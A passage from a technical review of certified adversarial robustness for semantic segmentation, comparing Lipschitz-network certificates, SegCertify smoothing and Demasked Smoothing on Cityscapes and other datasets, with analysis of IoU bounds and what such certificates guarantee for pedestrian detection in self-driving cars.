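| 0.025 | 21.15% | about 17% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% | about 7% |
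| 0.075 | 6.49% | below 3.83% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% | below 3.83% |

The bound falls by a third at ε = 0.01 and by more than nine tenths at ε = 0.1. This drop appears in both columns and matters more than the possible mistake in the costs.

The Lipschitz network's "person" IoU is also low before any attack. In 2016, Cordts and colleagues reported "person" IoUs between 69.5% and 77.1% for the fully convolutional networks they tested as baselines. The Lipschitz network scores at least 22 points lower than any of these, if the scores are computed in the same way.

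Massena and colleagues ran their attacks on pet images, not street scenes, so the true worst case for "person" at ε = 0.1 could be anywhere between 3.83% and 47.37%.

Certifying the whole test set reportedly took 38 seconds, or 8 milliseconds per image. Those figures imply about 4,750 images, close to the 5,000 finely labelled images in all of Cityscapes. The labels of the 1,525 official test images are not public, and an IoU certificate needs true labels, so "test set" more likely means the 500 validation images. That would make it 76 milliseconds per image, close to the roughly 0.1 seconds reported for a forward pass with a pixel accuracy certificate. The 8 milliseconds might cover the certificate alone. Both times are very short for a search over a million pixels.

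### Why pixel accuracy survives the same attack

At ε = 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is 81.8%, while the certified person IoU is 3.83%. These figures may not be directly comparable, because they may come from different networks. Massena and colleagues trained at least two for Cityscapes, one that maximises accuracy and one trained at τ = 20, and the certified pixel accuracy comes from the second.

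The appendix on IoU doesn't identify its network, but the paper states that everything except the accuracy comparison uses the low-temperature training, which suggests the second network. The clean person IoU of 47.37% is consistent with this. In all five baselines of Cordts and colleagues, the person IoU is 7 to 15 points above the mIoU, so the accuracy-maximising network, with an mIoU of 51.80%, should score above 47.37% on people. This is weak evidence, since a different way of averaging could also lower the score, but both figures probably come from the same network.

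Pixel accuracy and class IoU differ because an attack of size ε can flip at most (ε/r)² pixels of radius r, however large the image is. Suppose every pixel has a radius of 0.001 and people fill 1% of the image, or 10,486 pixels. At ε = 0.1 the attacker can flip up to 10,000 pixels, which lowers pixel accuracy by less than one percentage point. If all 10,000 are person pixels, only 486 remain correct, and the class IoU falls from 100% to 4.6%.

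If every pixel had the same radius of 0.001, though, an attack of size 0.01 could flip only 100 pixels and lower the IoU by one point, whereas the published bound falls by almost 16. Many person pixels must therefore have radii much smaller than 0.001. If the network finds 6,000 person pixels in an image, an attack with ε = 0.01 can erase a third of them only if the root-mean-square radius of those 2,000 pixels is at most 0.00022. People in street scenes have long outlines for their area, and margins tend to be small along outlines. Training may also contribute to the small radii, because an average over all pixels gives little weight to a class that covers so few of them.

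Small objects could also explain part of the early drop because, at equal margins, erasing a distant pedestrian takes a smaller attack than erasing a nearby one. The size of this effect depends on whether the published figure weights all images equally or all pixels equally.

### Combining images with a trial ratio

Standard Cityscapes scores are pooled, so the attacker's best way to spend the budget in one image depends on the counts in the others. Two images are enough to show it. In this example the network labels both perfectly, and the attacker has two options in each:

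| | Person pixels | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 10 | erase 8 (IoU 20%) | add 12 (IoU 45%) |
| Image B | 100 | erase 10 (IoU 90%) | add 5 (IoU 95%) |

Erasing is the worst attack on each image taken separately. The mean of the two minima is 55%, which is a valid bound for a score that averages over images but is not the worst pooled IoU. Summing the counts from each image's worst attack can overestimate the worst pooled IoU. Here the sum gives (2 + 90)/110 = 83.6%, but an attacker who adds 12 pixels in image A and erases 10 in image B lowers the pooled IoU to (10 + 90)/122 = 82.0%.

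The reason is that a false pixel does less damage when the IoU is already low. Within image A, the attacker can push the IoU down to 20%, where a false pixel does little damage. In the pooled score, the IoU stays above 80%, so a false pixel does more than four fifths as much damage as an erased one, and 12 false pixels do more damage than 8 erasures.

A method usually named after Werner Dinkelbach, who published it in 1967, removes the coupling between images. It asks whether the attacker can push the pooled IoU below some trial ratio λ. Writing eᵢ, fᵢ and Gᵢ for the counts in image i, that happens when

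$$\sum_i (G_i-e_i)<\lambda\sum_i (G_i+f_i),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i\big(e_i+\lambda f_i\big)>(1-\lambda)\sum_i G_i .$$

The ratio has become a sum with one term per image, so in each image the attacker maximises e + λf, in which an erased pixel counts as 1 and a false pixel as λ. The search over splits finds that maximum exactly if it keeps the highest value of e + λf instead of the lowest IoU.

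The search for the worst pooled IoU starts from a trial ratio λ, computes the most damaging attack on every image, and uses the resulting pooled IoU as the next λ. In the example, with λ = 0.836, adding 12 pixels in image A scores 10.0 (12 × 0.836) and erasing 8 scores 8, so the attack on A changes to adding pixels. In image B, erasing 10 pixels still does more damage than adding 5. These attacks give a pooled IoU of 82.0%. Repeating the calculation with λ = 0.820 gives the same attacks, so 82.0% is the minimum.

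The method needs few rounds because its trial ratios converge superlinearly to the optimum, as *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) reports in applying it to an unrelated problem. *Accelerated Dinkelbach method* (2025) notes that these ratios form a strictly decreasing sequence of upper bounds on the minimum. Stopping early is therefore unsafe for a certificate, because the current ratio may still be too high. The method also handles yes-or-no choices, such as whether to erase or keep a pixel. *Deep Learning Optimization of Two-State Pinching Antennas Systems* (2025) uses it with binary variables and notes that it reaches the global optimum as long as each subproblem is solved exactly, which the search over splits does.

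Checking a fixed IoU requirement takes only one round. Setting λ = 0.8 tests whether the pooled IoU in the example can fall below 80%. The most damaging attacks are worth 9.6 in image A and 10 in image B, for a total of 19.6. This is less than the required 0.2 × 110 = 22, so no attack within the budget can push the IoU below 80%.

Croce and colleagues faced the same coupling when they chose among three attacked versions of each test image to find the combination with the lowest mIoU. They judged an exact solution infeasible and used a greedy search. It starts with one attack for all images, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the mIoU. The search usually converged after 5 to 10 rounds. This is enough for an attack, because any combination gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case mIoU, but a certificate can't rely on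 such a search because a worse combination may exist. A trial ratio would solve their selection problem exactly for the IoU of a single class, but the method does not apply directly to mIoU, which is a sum of several ratios.

### Which average the published figure uses

Massena and colleagues don't say how they combined results across images. They define class IoU for a single image, search one image at a time, and mention no trial ratio. Massena's later slides list IoU among the metrics the method can certify but don't explain how the images were combined. The simplest reading is that 3.83% is the mean of each image's worst-case IoU, which would make it a valid bound on the image-averaged score but not comparable with the Cityscapes leaderboard. If they instead added up the counts from each image's worst attack, the figure would be an estimate of the pooled worst case, not a guarantee.

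A mean over images also needs a rule for images without people. Their clean IoU is 0/0, and a single false pixel turns it into zero. Leaving these images out would hide attacks that make the model predict people on an empty road. Counting 0/0 as 100% would let one false pixel lower the score of a whole image from 100% to zero. The pooled version avoids both problems because it adds the false pixels from these images to the denominator.

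The per-image IoU is also worth reporting. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends image-level scores as a complement to the pooled one because they are less biased towards large objects and because a histogram of them shows the images on which a network does worst. The certificate already produces a worst-case IoU for every image, so such a histogram would take no extra computation. It would also show whether 3.83% reflects nearly all images having a bound close to zero or a few large, well-recognised people raising the average.

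### Bounds on mIoU

Averaging the certified IoUs of all K classes gives a valid lower bound on mIoU:

$$\min_{\text{attacks}}\ \frac1K\sum_k \text{IoU}_k\;\ge\;\frac1K\sum_k\ \min_{\text{attacks}}\text{IoU}_k .$$

Under the attack that minimises the left side, each class's IoU is still at least its own minimum. But the right side lets the attacker use the full budget on each class separately, just as a per-pixel bound does for each pixel.

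Suppose an image has 19 classes with 10 pixels each, all correctly labelled, and the budget allows any five labels to be changed. Spending all five changes on one class lowers its IoU to 5/10. The same minimum applies to every class, so the average of the minima is 50%. But a real attacker has only five changes for the whole image. Each change can lower the IoU of two classes, because one class loses the pixel and another gains it as a false positive. The most harmful choice takes five pixels from one class and gives each to a different class, which still leaves the mIoU at 95.0%.

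A bound that shares one budget between the classes can be much closer. For every class,

$$\frac{G-e}{G+f}\;\ge\;1-\frac{e+f}{G}.$$

A pixel that moves from class c to class d therefore lowers the sum of these simpler bounds by 1/G_c + 1/G_d, whatever else the attacker does. The problem becomes an ordinary knapsack in which each change has a fixed value and uses some of the attacker's budget. In the example, five changes lower the sum by 0.2 each, so the guaranteed mIoU is 1 − 1/19, or 94.7%. For pooled scores, the counts G cover the whole dataset and are known in advance, so each image can be solved separately without a trial ratio. The simpler bound is weak for rare classes because it becomes negative once the mistakes in a class outnumber its true pixels, and a few such classes can make the total useless. In street scenes, this bound would probably help only at very small budgets.

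The class-averaged accuracy in Croce and colleagues' attack weights pixels similarly, with each correct pixel of a class counting for 1/G. It is easy to certify because its denominators are fixed, but it is only an upper bound on mIoU, so certifying it does not certify mIoU. Massena and colleagues publish a worst-case IoU only for "person", so there is no certified mIoU for their street-scene network yet.

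## How strong, tight and costly the certificates are

The certification systems differ in what they bound, how certain the bound is and how long it takes to compute. This table shows the largest segmentation test for each. AdaptiveCertify has no separate row because it counts the same kind of votes as SegCertify.

| System | What it bounds | How it counts pixels | Guarantee | Undecided cases | Largest network and image | Time per image |
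|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | pixel accuracy | one by one | 99.9% confidence per image | abstains on pixels | HRNetV2, 66 million parameters, 2048 × 1024 | 93 s |
| SegCertify with a denoiser | pixel accuracy | one by one | 99.9% confidence per image | abstains on pixels | 552-million-parameter denoiser and 571-million-parameter ViT, 2048 × 1024 | 131 s (with HRNet) |
| Localized smoothing | pixel accuracy | collectively | high probability | abstains on pixels | DeepLabv3, 1024 × 512 | 1,204 s |
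| Formal verification | share of correct pixels | collectively (Carvana benchmark) | certain | may leave the question open | simplified U-Net, under 1 million parameters, 47 × 31 | up to 300 s |
| Sampling-based reachability | stability under typical perturbations | one by one | 99.7% confidence, 99% coverage | marks pixels unknown | HRNetV2, 66 million parameters, 2048 × 1024 | 210 s |
| Lipschitz network | pixel accuracy, FNR, class IoU, stability | collectively | certain | none | DeepLabV3, 1024 × 1024 | 0.1 s |

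Fischer and colleagues timed SegCertify on a consumer graphics card, while the localized smoothing and Lipschitz times come from an A100. The sampling method of Hashemi and colleagues gives no worst-case bound, so its row isn't comparable with the others.

Denoising adds 39 seconds to SegCertify's time with HRNet, an increase that Laousy and colleagues call minor. Extra computation doesn't always improve a certificate, though. When Fischer and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over six image sizes and their mirror images, the process took 1,040 seconds per image and certified accuracy was 88%, the same as with a single size.

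### The direct comparison on Cityscapes

Massena and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Both methods used a DeepLabV3 architecture, but SegCertify's version had ordinary layers and was trained on noisy images. For each SegCertify run, they tried six noise levels from 0.15 to 0.5 and kept the best. The ± figures are standard deviations over five runs.

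| Budget ε | Method | Passes through the network | Certified pixel accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.80% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 53.48 ± 0.59% | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 83.13 ± 0.33% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.34% | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 38.91 ± 0.53% | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 84.84 ± 0.73% | 63.3 |

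An abstention counts as an error, as in Fischer and colleagues' own results. Massena and colleagues argue that a missing label still hinders any system that relies on the segmentation. A model that labels 80% of the pixels correctly, labels 5% wrongly and abstains on 15% scores 80%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise its score to 94% and reward models for abstaining on difficult pixels. The Lipschitz network labels every pixel, so the rule doesn't affect its score.

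SegCertify does badly with 60 passes because so few votes force it to use strong noise. Its radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), and 60 votes are too few to establish a high threshold τ for a million pixels at once. At ε = 0.17, even 60 unanimous votes fail the strictest test unless σ is at least 0.31. Only two of the six noise levels, 0.4 and 0.5, are high enough to certify anything, and a network makes many more mistakes on images that noisy. With 120 votes the minimum σ falls to 0.17, so SegCertify can use σ = 0.2.

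The best smoothed accuracy is higher at ε = 0.17 than at ε = 0.1, although a larger budget can only make the true worst case worse. The extra passes at ε = 0.17, 120 instead of 80, cannot fully explain this result. If SegCertify uses the lowest threshold that gives the required radius, the strictest test allows two dissenting votes out of 80 at ε = 0.1 but only one out of 120 at ε = 0.17, so the test at ε = 0.17 is harder for every pixel. The threshold at ε = 0.1 may have been higher than necessary. At τ = 0.75, the value Fischer and colleagues mostly used, all 80 votes would have to agree. The two runs may also have used separately trained networks.

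A certificate for ε = 0.17 also covers every attack of size 0.1, so SegCertify's 84.84% also holds at ε = 0.1, with about one extra second of computation per image. This widens the Lipschitz network's deficit at ε = 0.1 from 1.3 to 3.0 points. At ε = 0.17, the deficit is 7.5 points.

### How fair the comparison is

Massena and colleagues put the Lipschitz network at about 600 times faster than SegCertify, but most of SegCertify's time isn't spent running the network. Going from 60 to 120 passes at ε = 0.17 adds only 3 seconds, or 0.05 seconds per pass. By that estimate, 120 passes take about 6 seconds and the other 57 seconds are fixed overhead, presumably mostly the p-value calculations, which Fischer and colleagues did not optimise. With precomputed p-values, SegCertify would still be about 60 times slower than the Lipschitz network, and 6 seconds is too slow for a moving car.

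The Lipschitz results cover the whole test set, while SegCertify's cover 100 images. If certified accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points across images, an average over 100 images has a standard error of 0.6 points. An error of that size could matter for a difference of 1.3 points but not for one of 7.5.

A larger problem is that the comparison leaves out stronger smoothed models. Fischer and colleagues' 88% at a radius of 0.17 is almost 11 points above the Lipschitz network's figure. On half-size images, they reached 82% at a radius of 0.82, while the Lipschitz network reaches 82% only at ε = 0.1, about an eighth of that radius. They also tried consistency training, which rewards a network for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image. At the 0.17 radius, this left accuracy on full-size images at 88% and raised mIoU from 0.59 to 0.63.

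These figures are for images twice as wide as those in the direct comparison, and Massena and colleagues don't explain how they made their images square. If they averaged neighbouring columns, an attack of 0.24 on the original image would become at most 0.17 on the narrower one. Their certificate would then be somewhat stronger than it looks, but not by enough to close the eightfold gap.

Massena and colleagues acknowledge that Lipschitz networks struggle to match the best smoothed models, including those that use diffusion models. On Cityscapes, however, denoising has no clear advantage. At a radius of 0.17, Laousy and colleagues certified 77% of pixels by running two networks, with 1.1 billion parameters in total, 110 times each, while the Lipschitz network certifies 77.34% in one pass.

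### Variation between training runs

The Lipschitz results have no ± figures. The bound involves no randomness, but training does, so a second network trained the same way could have a different certified accuracy.

The variation can be very large for image classifiers. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% accuracy and used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check 100 images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. At an l∞ budget of 0.007, the networks were certifiably robust on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The standard deviation of their ordinary accuracy was only 0.057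 points.

On a second dataset, where the task is to detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the budget. Le and Cao also split the test images into two halves to see whether a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 96.6% for the digits but as low as 31.1% for Mars. Choosing the most robust of several trained networks may therefore not help on new images.

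Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing. They list 11 papers that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. But their largest variation for the digits occurred at a budget where about half of the images were certifiable, and at such a budget a modest difference in margins can decide the outcome for many images at once. They also used ordinary training, which does nothing to control robustness. Most of the 11 papers train networks specifically to be certifiable, which may well reduce the variation.

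The same reservation applies to segmentation. Massena and colleagues' loss function directly increases margins, so their certified accuracy probably varies much less than 28.9 points between runs. Averaging over a million pixels also reduces some random variation, but not variation that affects the whole network, such as smaller margins overall. Without repeated training runs, the 1.3-point difference at ε = 0.1 is too small to rank the two methods. The gap between 81.8% at ε = 0.1 and 82% at a radius of 0.82 is much harder to attribute to chance.

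### One network, two certificates

SegCertify might have been more accurate in the direct comparison because smoothing gives tighter bounds, or because the unconstrained network is better at segmentation. To separate the two, Massena and colleagues applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, using images of 128 by 128 pixels and ε = 0.1. For each number of votes, they chose the best of seven noise levels from 0.035 to 0.3, and they allowed SegCertify a failure probability of 1%.

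SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that its advantage on Cityscapes with only 80 or 120 noisy copies comes mainly from its better base network.

SegCertify improves with more votes because it can use weaker noise. With 100 votes, even a unanimous pixel can pass the strictest test only if σ is at least 0.09. This minimum falls to 0.046 with 1,000 votes and 0.034 with 10,000.

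The test favours the Lipschitz bound in one respect. Massena and colleagues trained this network to have wide margins and don't mention training it on noisy images, which SegCertify normally relies on. With noise training, the smoothed version might need fewer votes to overtake the Lipschitz bound. The test also doesn't measure how tight the Lipschitz bound is, because the two certificates apply to different models whose true worst cases may differ. The Lipschitz bound applies to the network itself, and SegCertify applies to a majority vote over the network's outputs.

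### How close attacks come to the bound

To measure tightness, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet images with ALMA, PDPGD and ASMA. ALMA and PDPGD treat an attack as a constrained optimisation problem and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the labels. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for labels that have not changed yet and adjusts its weight during the search. PDPGD alternates between updating the perturbation and updating the weight of the constraint. ASMA, the adaptive segmentation mask attack, pushes the output towards a chosen label map and concentrates on pixels that don't match it yet.

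For each image and budget, Massena and colleagues recorded the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. They then plotted the average next to the certified accuracy. The true worst case lies between the two curves, which are close together at small budgets and move apart as ε grows.

They give three explanations for the widening gap:

- The bound is tight at small budgets, and certifying larger ones takes a network that is more robust and less accurate.
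- As ε grows, fewer of the output changes that the bound allows can come from a real image.
- The attacks may miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under attack can look too good.

The first point partly restates the result. At ε = 0, both curves equal the clean accuracy for any network, so they will be close together at small budgets even if the bound is loose. Comparing the losses in accuracy is a better measure of tightness. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, an attack lowers it to 89% and the certificate guarantees 87%. The gap is only two points, but the certificate allows a three-point loss, which is three times the loss the attack caused.

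The other two explanations are both plausible. If the second is right, the network is more robust than its certificate indicates, and a better bound could prove it. If the third is right, a stronger attack could bring accuracy down towards the certificate. The experiment gives only the distance between the curves, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of attacks makes the third explanation hard to dismiss. ALMA and PDPGD search for the smallest perturbation that reaches a goal, whereas this test measures how much damage a fixed budget can do. Massena and colleagues call the segmentation attack by Rony and colleagues a much stronger baseline than attacks adapted from classification, yet they don't list it among the three they used. That attack minimises the l∞ norm, so it would need some adaptation. Croce and colleagues' ensemble halved the accuracy that CosPGD had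 left, which shows how much a stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy.

The certificate could guide a stronger attack. Its sorted list of radii shows which pixels are easiest to flip, so an attacker could target those first and ignore pixels with wide margins. If this attack also fell far short of the bound, the second explanation would become more likely.

On Cityscapes, the bound depends heavily on very small margins. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.17, certified accuracy falls by 4.5 points, or about 47,000 pixels per image. The squared budget grows by only 0.0189, so these pixels have a root-mean-square radius of roughly 0.0006. They are certified at ε = 0.1 only because the bound counts pixels collectively. The attacks covered only pet images, so it is unknown whether any real perturbation can flip 47,000 such pixels together.

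### What each side can claim

Smoothing has achieved higher certified accuracy on street scenes, at budgets several times larger and with standard architectures. Running more votes can also improve a certificate without retraining the network. Schuchardt and colleagues say their collective method would work with any future base certificate that needs no sampling, so the computation required may fall.

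Of the certificates in the table, only the one for Lipschitz networks is fast enough for live use on street scenes. Speed matters after deployment because a car that relies on SegCertify's guarantee has to run the full vote on every camera image, whereas a Lipschitz certificate covers a network that runs once per image. A minute per image may seem acceptable for a safety test before deployment, but it is too slow for a moving car.

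One pass of a Lipschitz network also gives the bound for every perturbation budget ε, since the sorted radii don't depend on ε. SegCertify's threshold fixes a single radius. Certifying several radii from the same votes with joint confidence requires a further multiple-testing correction.

Neither method has shown an advantage on small and rare classes, because the direct comparison covers only pixel accuracy. Comparing their bounds on the person FNR for the same images would help show which does better. Smoothing might, since it certifies more pixels overall, but it often abstains at object boundaries, which makes this less likely.

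## What a certificate guarantees in a road scene

Suppose a car's camera takes a 1024 by 1024 street image with one distant pedestrian, who covers 400 pixels, or 0.04% of the image. A Lipschitz network labels 360 of these pixels "person" and the other 40 "building". For simplicity, assume each of the 360 correct pixels has a radius of 0.006 and the attack budget is 0.1.

### Test-set averages, known labels and run time

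Massena and colleagues report a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% for Cityscapes at this budget, averaged over test images. This allows an attack to mislabel about 191,000 pixels in an average image, 477 times as many as the pedestrian covers, and the number can be higher in individual images.

The average is proven for the test set but is only a statistical estimate for other images. If the test set had 500 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling error, would give 95% confidence that the certified average is at least 76.3% for new images of the same kind, meaning German streets without heavy rain or snow.

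A guarantee for this particular image is much more specific, but it requires the true labels. An attack of size 0.1 can flip at most 277 pixels that have a radius of 0.006. The network already misses 40 of the pedestrian's 400 pixels without an attack, so at most 317 can be wrong, which gives an FNR of at most 79%. An engineer can compute this bound in the laboratory after an annotator has outlined the pedestrian.

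On the road there are no ground-truth labels, so the software can certify only that its predictions are stable. If the network labels a group of 360 pixels "person", the software can prove that at least 83 of them would keep that label under attack. It can't detect that 40 of the pedestrian's pixels are missing from the group, or verify that the group is a person at all. If the network had labelled all 400 of the pedestrian's pixels "building" with wide margins, their certified stability would be 100% even though the pedestrian's FNR would also be 100%.

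### When the image has already been attacked

A laboratory certificate is computed from a clean image. A run-time certificate is computed from the image the camera delivers, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attack stayed within ε, the certificate still covers the clean image, but if the attack erased the pedestrian, there is no "person" group left to check.

The Lipschitz bound can help here if the software uses it in reverse, to find which pixels could have been labelled "person" before an attack. The IoU certificate already includes the quantity needed, b, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that could change a pixel's label to "person". An attack of size 0.1 can have erased 400 person pixels only if their values of b in the received image have a root mean square of at most 0.1/√400 = 0.005. A stretch of road with logits of 5 for road and −2 for person has b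 ≈ 4.9 if L = 1, so an attack of size 0.1 can't have erased anyone there whom the network would otherwise have found.

Massena and colleagues don't test this use of their bound. It would probably raise many false alarms where margins are small, and it can't reveal a pedestrian the network misses even without an attack.

### Can the whole pedestrian vanish?

Suppose the same street also has nearby people who cover 19,600 pixels, so that the class "person" has 20,000 pixels in total. Even with a certified FNR as low as 2% for the class, an attacker could still erase all 400 pixels of the distant pedestrian.

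The remedy is to restrict the bound to the pedestrian's own pixels, as with the connected groups that Massena and colleagues check at run time. They call the worst change to such a group a "vanishing attack". To rule out disappearance, an engineer also has to decide how few pixels count as having disappeared. If the network finds T of the pedestrian's pixels and the planning software reacts to any m of them, the attacker has to flip at least T − m + 1. With the radii sorted from smallest to largest, the pedestrian cannot disappear as long as

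$$\sum_{k=1}^{T-m+1} r_{(k)}^2>\varepsilon^2 .$$

In the example, if the planner reacts to 50 pixels, the attacker must flip 311, which takes a budget of at least 0.006 × √311 ≈ 0.106. This is more than 0.1, so the certificate rules out disappearance. If the planner needs 100 pixels, the attacker only has to flip 261, and the guaranteed minimum budget drops to 0.097, so the certificate no longer rules out disappearance.

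The radius of 0.006 is generous, since the Cityscapes pixels that lose their certificate between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.17 have a root-mean-square radius of only about 0.0006. With radii that small, the certificate couldn't rule out losing all 360 pixels at budgets above about 0.011. The published bound on "person" IoU falls to 3.83% at ε = 0.1, which also suggests that few distant pedestrians would pass this test.

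Counting pixels can also miss failures that depend on which pixels change. Suppose the 360 pixels form a block 12 wide and 30 high, and the planner discards connected groups of fewer than 50 pixels as noise. If every fifth row changes its label, the block splits into six slices of 48 pixels, and the planner discards them all, even though 288 pixels are still labelled "person". This takes only 72 flips, for which the bound guarantees a budget of just 0.051. A planner that counts all the person pixels within a small window, whether or not they touch, avoids this problem, and the bound then applies to it directly.

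In other cases the pixel count exaggerates the danger. Suppose a pixel has logits of 2.0 for person, 1.9 for rider and 0.5 for building. A tiny attack can change its label to rider, since the ordinary radius is only 0.07 for L = 1, but this doesn't affect a planner that brakes for both classes. Changing the label to a non-human class takes a perturbation of at least 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, so the sum should use that value for this planner.

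### Changes outside the l2 ball

A budget of 0.1 is tiny compared with most things that happen to a camera image on the road:

| Change to a 1024 by 1024 image | l2 norm |
|---|---|
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 |
| A patch of 10 by 10 pixels turns from black to white | 17 |
| The camera moves slightly, and 5% of the values change by 20 grey levels | 31 |

If sensor noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, two photographs of a still scene differ by about 10, a hundred times the budget, so a certificate for the first doesn't cover the second. The network may well label both alike, since random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size, but that is an empirical finding about the network, and the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

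Weather is an even larger change. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) notes that it affects both the scene and the sensors that record it. Unfamiliar objects cause errors even when the image is undisturbed. A network trained on 19 classes must assign one of them to a mattress lying in the lane, and if it chooses "road" by a wide margin, the certificate will confirm that the label is stable even though it is wrong.

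Some certificates are designed for changes of this kind. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies systems that combine several sensors against transformations such as rotation and shifting. It uses randomized smoothing with different noise for different sensors and divides the range of transformations into a grid. Methods that use such a grid usually certify each grid point with enough margin to cover the transformations between it and its neighbours. A two-degree rotation can change millions of colour values, but it has only one parameter, so a grid can cover it even though an l2 ball can't. *COMMIT* gives lower bounds for object detection and bounding-box overlap, but not for the labels of individual pixels.

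### A certificate against patches

A patch attack is more practical in traffic than a faint change to every pixel, because an attacker can print a sticker and doesn't need access to the camera. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) defines a patch attack as one that controls the pixel values within one region of the image. Its examples include a detector that misses a stop sign and a lane detector that veers to the left.

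Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) introduced Demasked Smoothing in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first certified defence against patch attacks for segmentation. The patch may contain anything and sit anywhere, but the defender has to know its maximum size. The method hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting model, and segments each repaired version with an ordinary network. It has two modes, which give different guarantees.

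Recovery mode is meant to return the right label despite the patch. The best version divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes five masked copies, each of which shows every fifth column and hides the rest. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two of the five copies. The method then takes a majority vote at each pixel. If all five copies agree on a pixel's label in the clean image, at least three still agree after any patch attack, so the label cannot change. With other masks, a patch can affect three or four copies, and the vote then needs seven or nine copies. Unlike SegCertify, the method uses no random sampling, so it has no failure probability.

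Detection mode keeps the output of the original network and only checks it. Each mask now hides only one wide column, and the columns overlap so that at least one of them completely covers any possible patch. For a patch 102 pixels wide in a 1024-pixel-wide image, ten masks, each 200 pixels wide, are enough. A pixel passes the check if its label in every repaired version matches its label in the original output.

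The proof uses the mask that hides the patch completely. With this mask, the repaired image is the same with or without the attack, and so is its segmentation. If a pixel passes on the clean image, its original label matches the one in that segmentation. If it also passes on the attacked image, its new label matches too, so the attack has not changed it. An attacker can therefore change a certified label only by triggering an alert.

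Yatsura and colleagues tested the method on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 classes, and on COCO-Stuff-10K, but not on road data. The patch covered 1% of the image in detection mode and 0.5% in recovery mode:

| Mode and dataset | mIoU | Certified and correct pixels | Certified recall, all classes | Certified recall, large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, ADE20K | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 57.3% |
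| Detection, COCO-Stuff-10K | 37.8% | 47.1% | 26.8% | 56.9% |
| Recovery, ADE20K | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 41.3% |
| Recovery, COCO-Stuff-10K | 21.9% | 29.5% | 11.1% | 36.7% |

Certified recall is a lower bound on 1 − FNR, so recovery mode on ADE20K guarantees an FNR of at most 87%, averaged over all classes. Its mIoU is less than half that of the unprotected network, which is the mIoU in the detection row because detection leaves the output unchanged. Detection raises false alerts, and on clean ADE20K images 20% of the pixels are correctly labelled but raise an alert. This is evidently a share of all pixels, although Yatsura and colleagues describe it as a share of the correctly classified ones, because it and the certified share add up to the same 83.6% for both types of mask they tried. About 24% of the correctly classified pixels therefore raise an alert.

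Both modes handle the distant pedestrian poorly. A patch that covers 0.5% of the street image is 72 pixels wide, so in recovery mode a pedestrian 12 pixels wide usually appears in only one of the five copies. In the other four, no part of the pedestrian is visible, and the inpainting model will most likely fill the gap with background. The vote then removes the pedestrian even without an attack. In detection mode, at least one mask hides the pedestrian completely and the repaired version shows background, so the pedestrian's pixels raise an alert on the clean image. These pixels keep the label "person" but are not certified.

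Large classes such as road, building and sky do much better, because parts of them are visible in every masked copy. Yatsura and colleagues regard small objects as fundamentally difficult under this threat, since even a human couldn't segment an object that a patch covers. But some of the difficulty comes from the method itself, because its masks also hide small objects that no patch covers.

### Time limits and abstentions

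At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the 0.1 seconds that the Lipschitz network takes to segment an image and certify the result, and about 880 metres while SegCertify processes one image with 120 noisy copies. Yatsura and colleagues certified the 2,000 validation images of ADE20K in recovery mode in about 1.2 hours, using five data-centre graphics cards. At that rate, each image takes 2.2 seconds, in which the car travels 30 metres. All three times come from hardware more powerful than a car is likely to carry.

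Even a small failure probability per image adds up over a continuous stream. SegCertify usually allows a failure probability of 0.001 per image, which at ten images per second permits an average of up to 36 images with a false certificate per hour. Most of these errors would probably involve a few unimportant pixels, but the guarantee doesn't identify which errors those are. An attacker also gets a new perturbation budget for every image, so a bound on each image separately doesn't limit how long a pedestrian can stay hidden.

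Planning software has to decide how to treat pixels that have no label. Treating them as obstacles is cautious, but SegCertify abstains on about a tenth of a street image, often along the edges of objects, so the software would register false obstacles along kerbs. Treating them as free space could be fatal. Carrying over the label from the previous image works only if that label was right and the scene hasn't moved much. An attacker who can't create a wrong label may also settle for causing abstentions, because a car that stops in traffic for no reason is a hazard too. Alerts from Demasked Smoothing raise the same problem.

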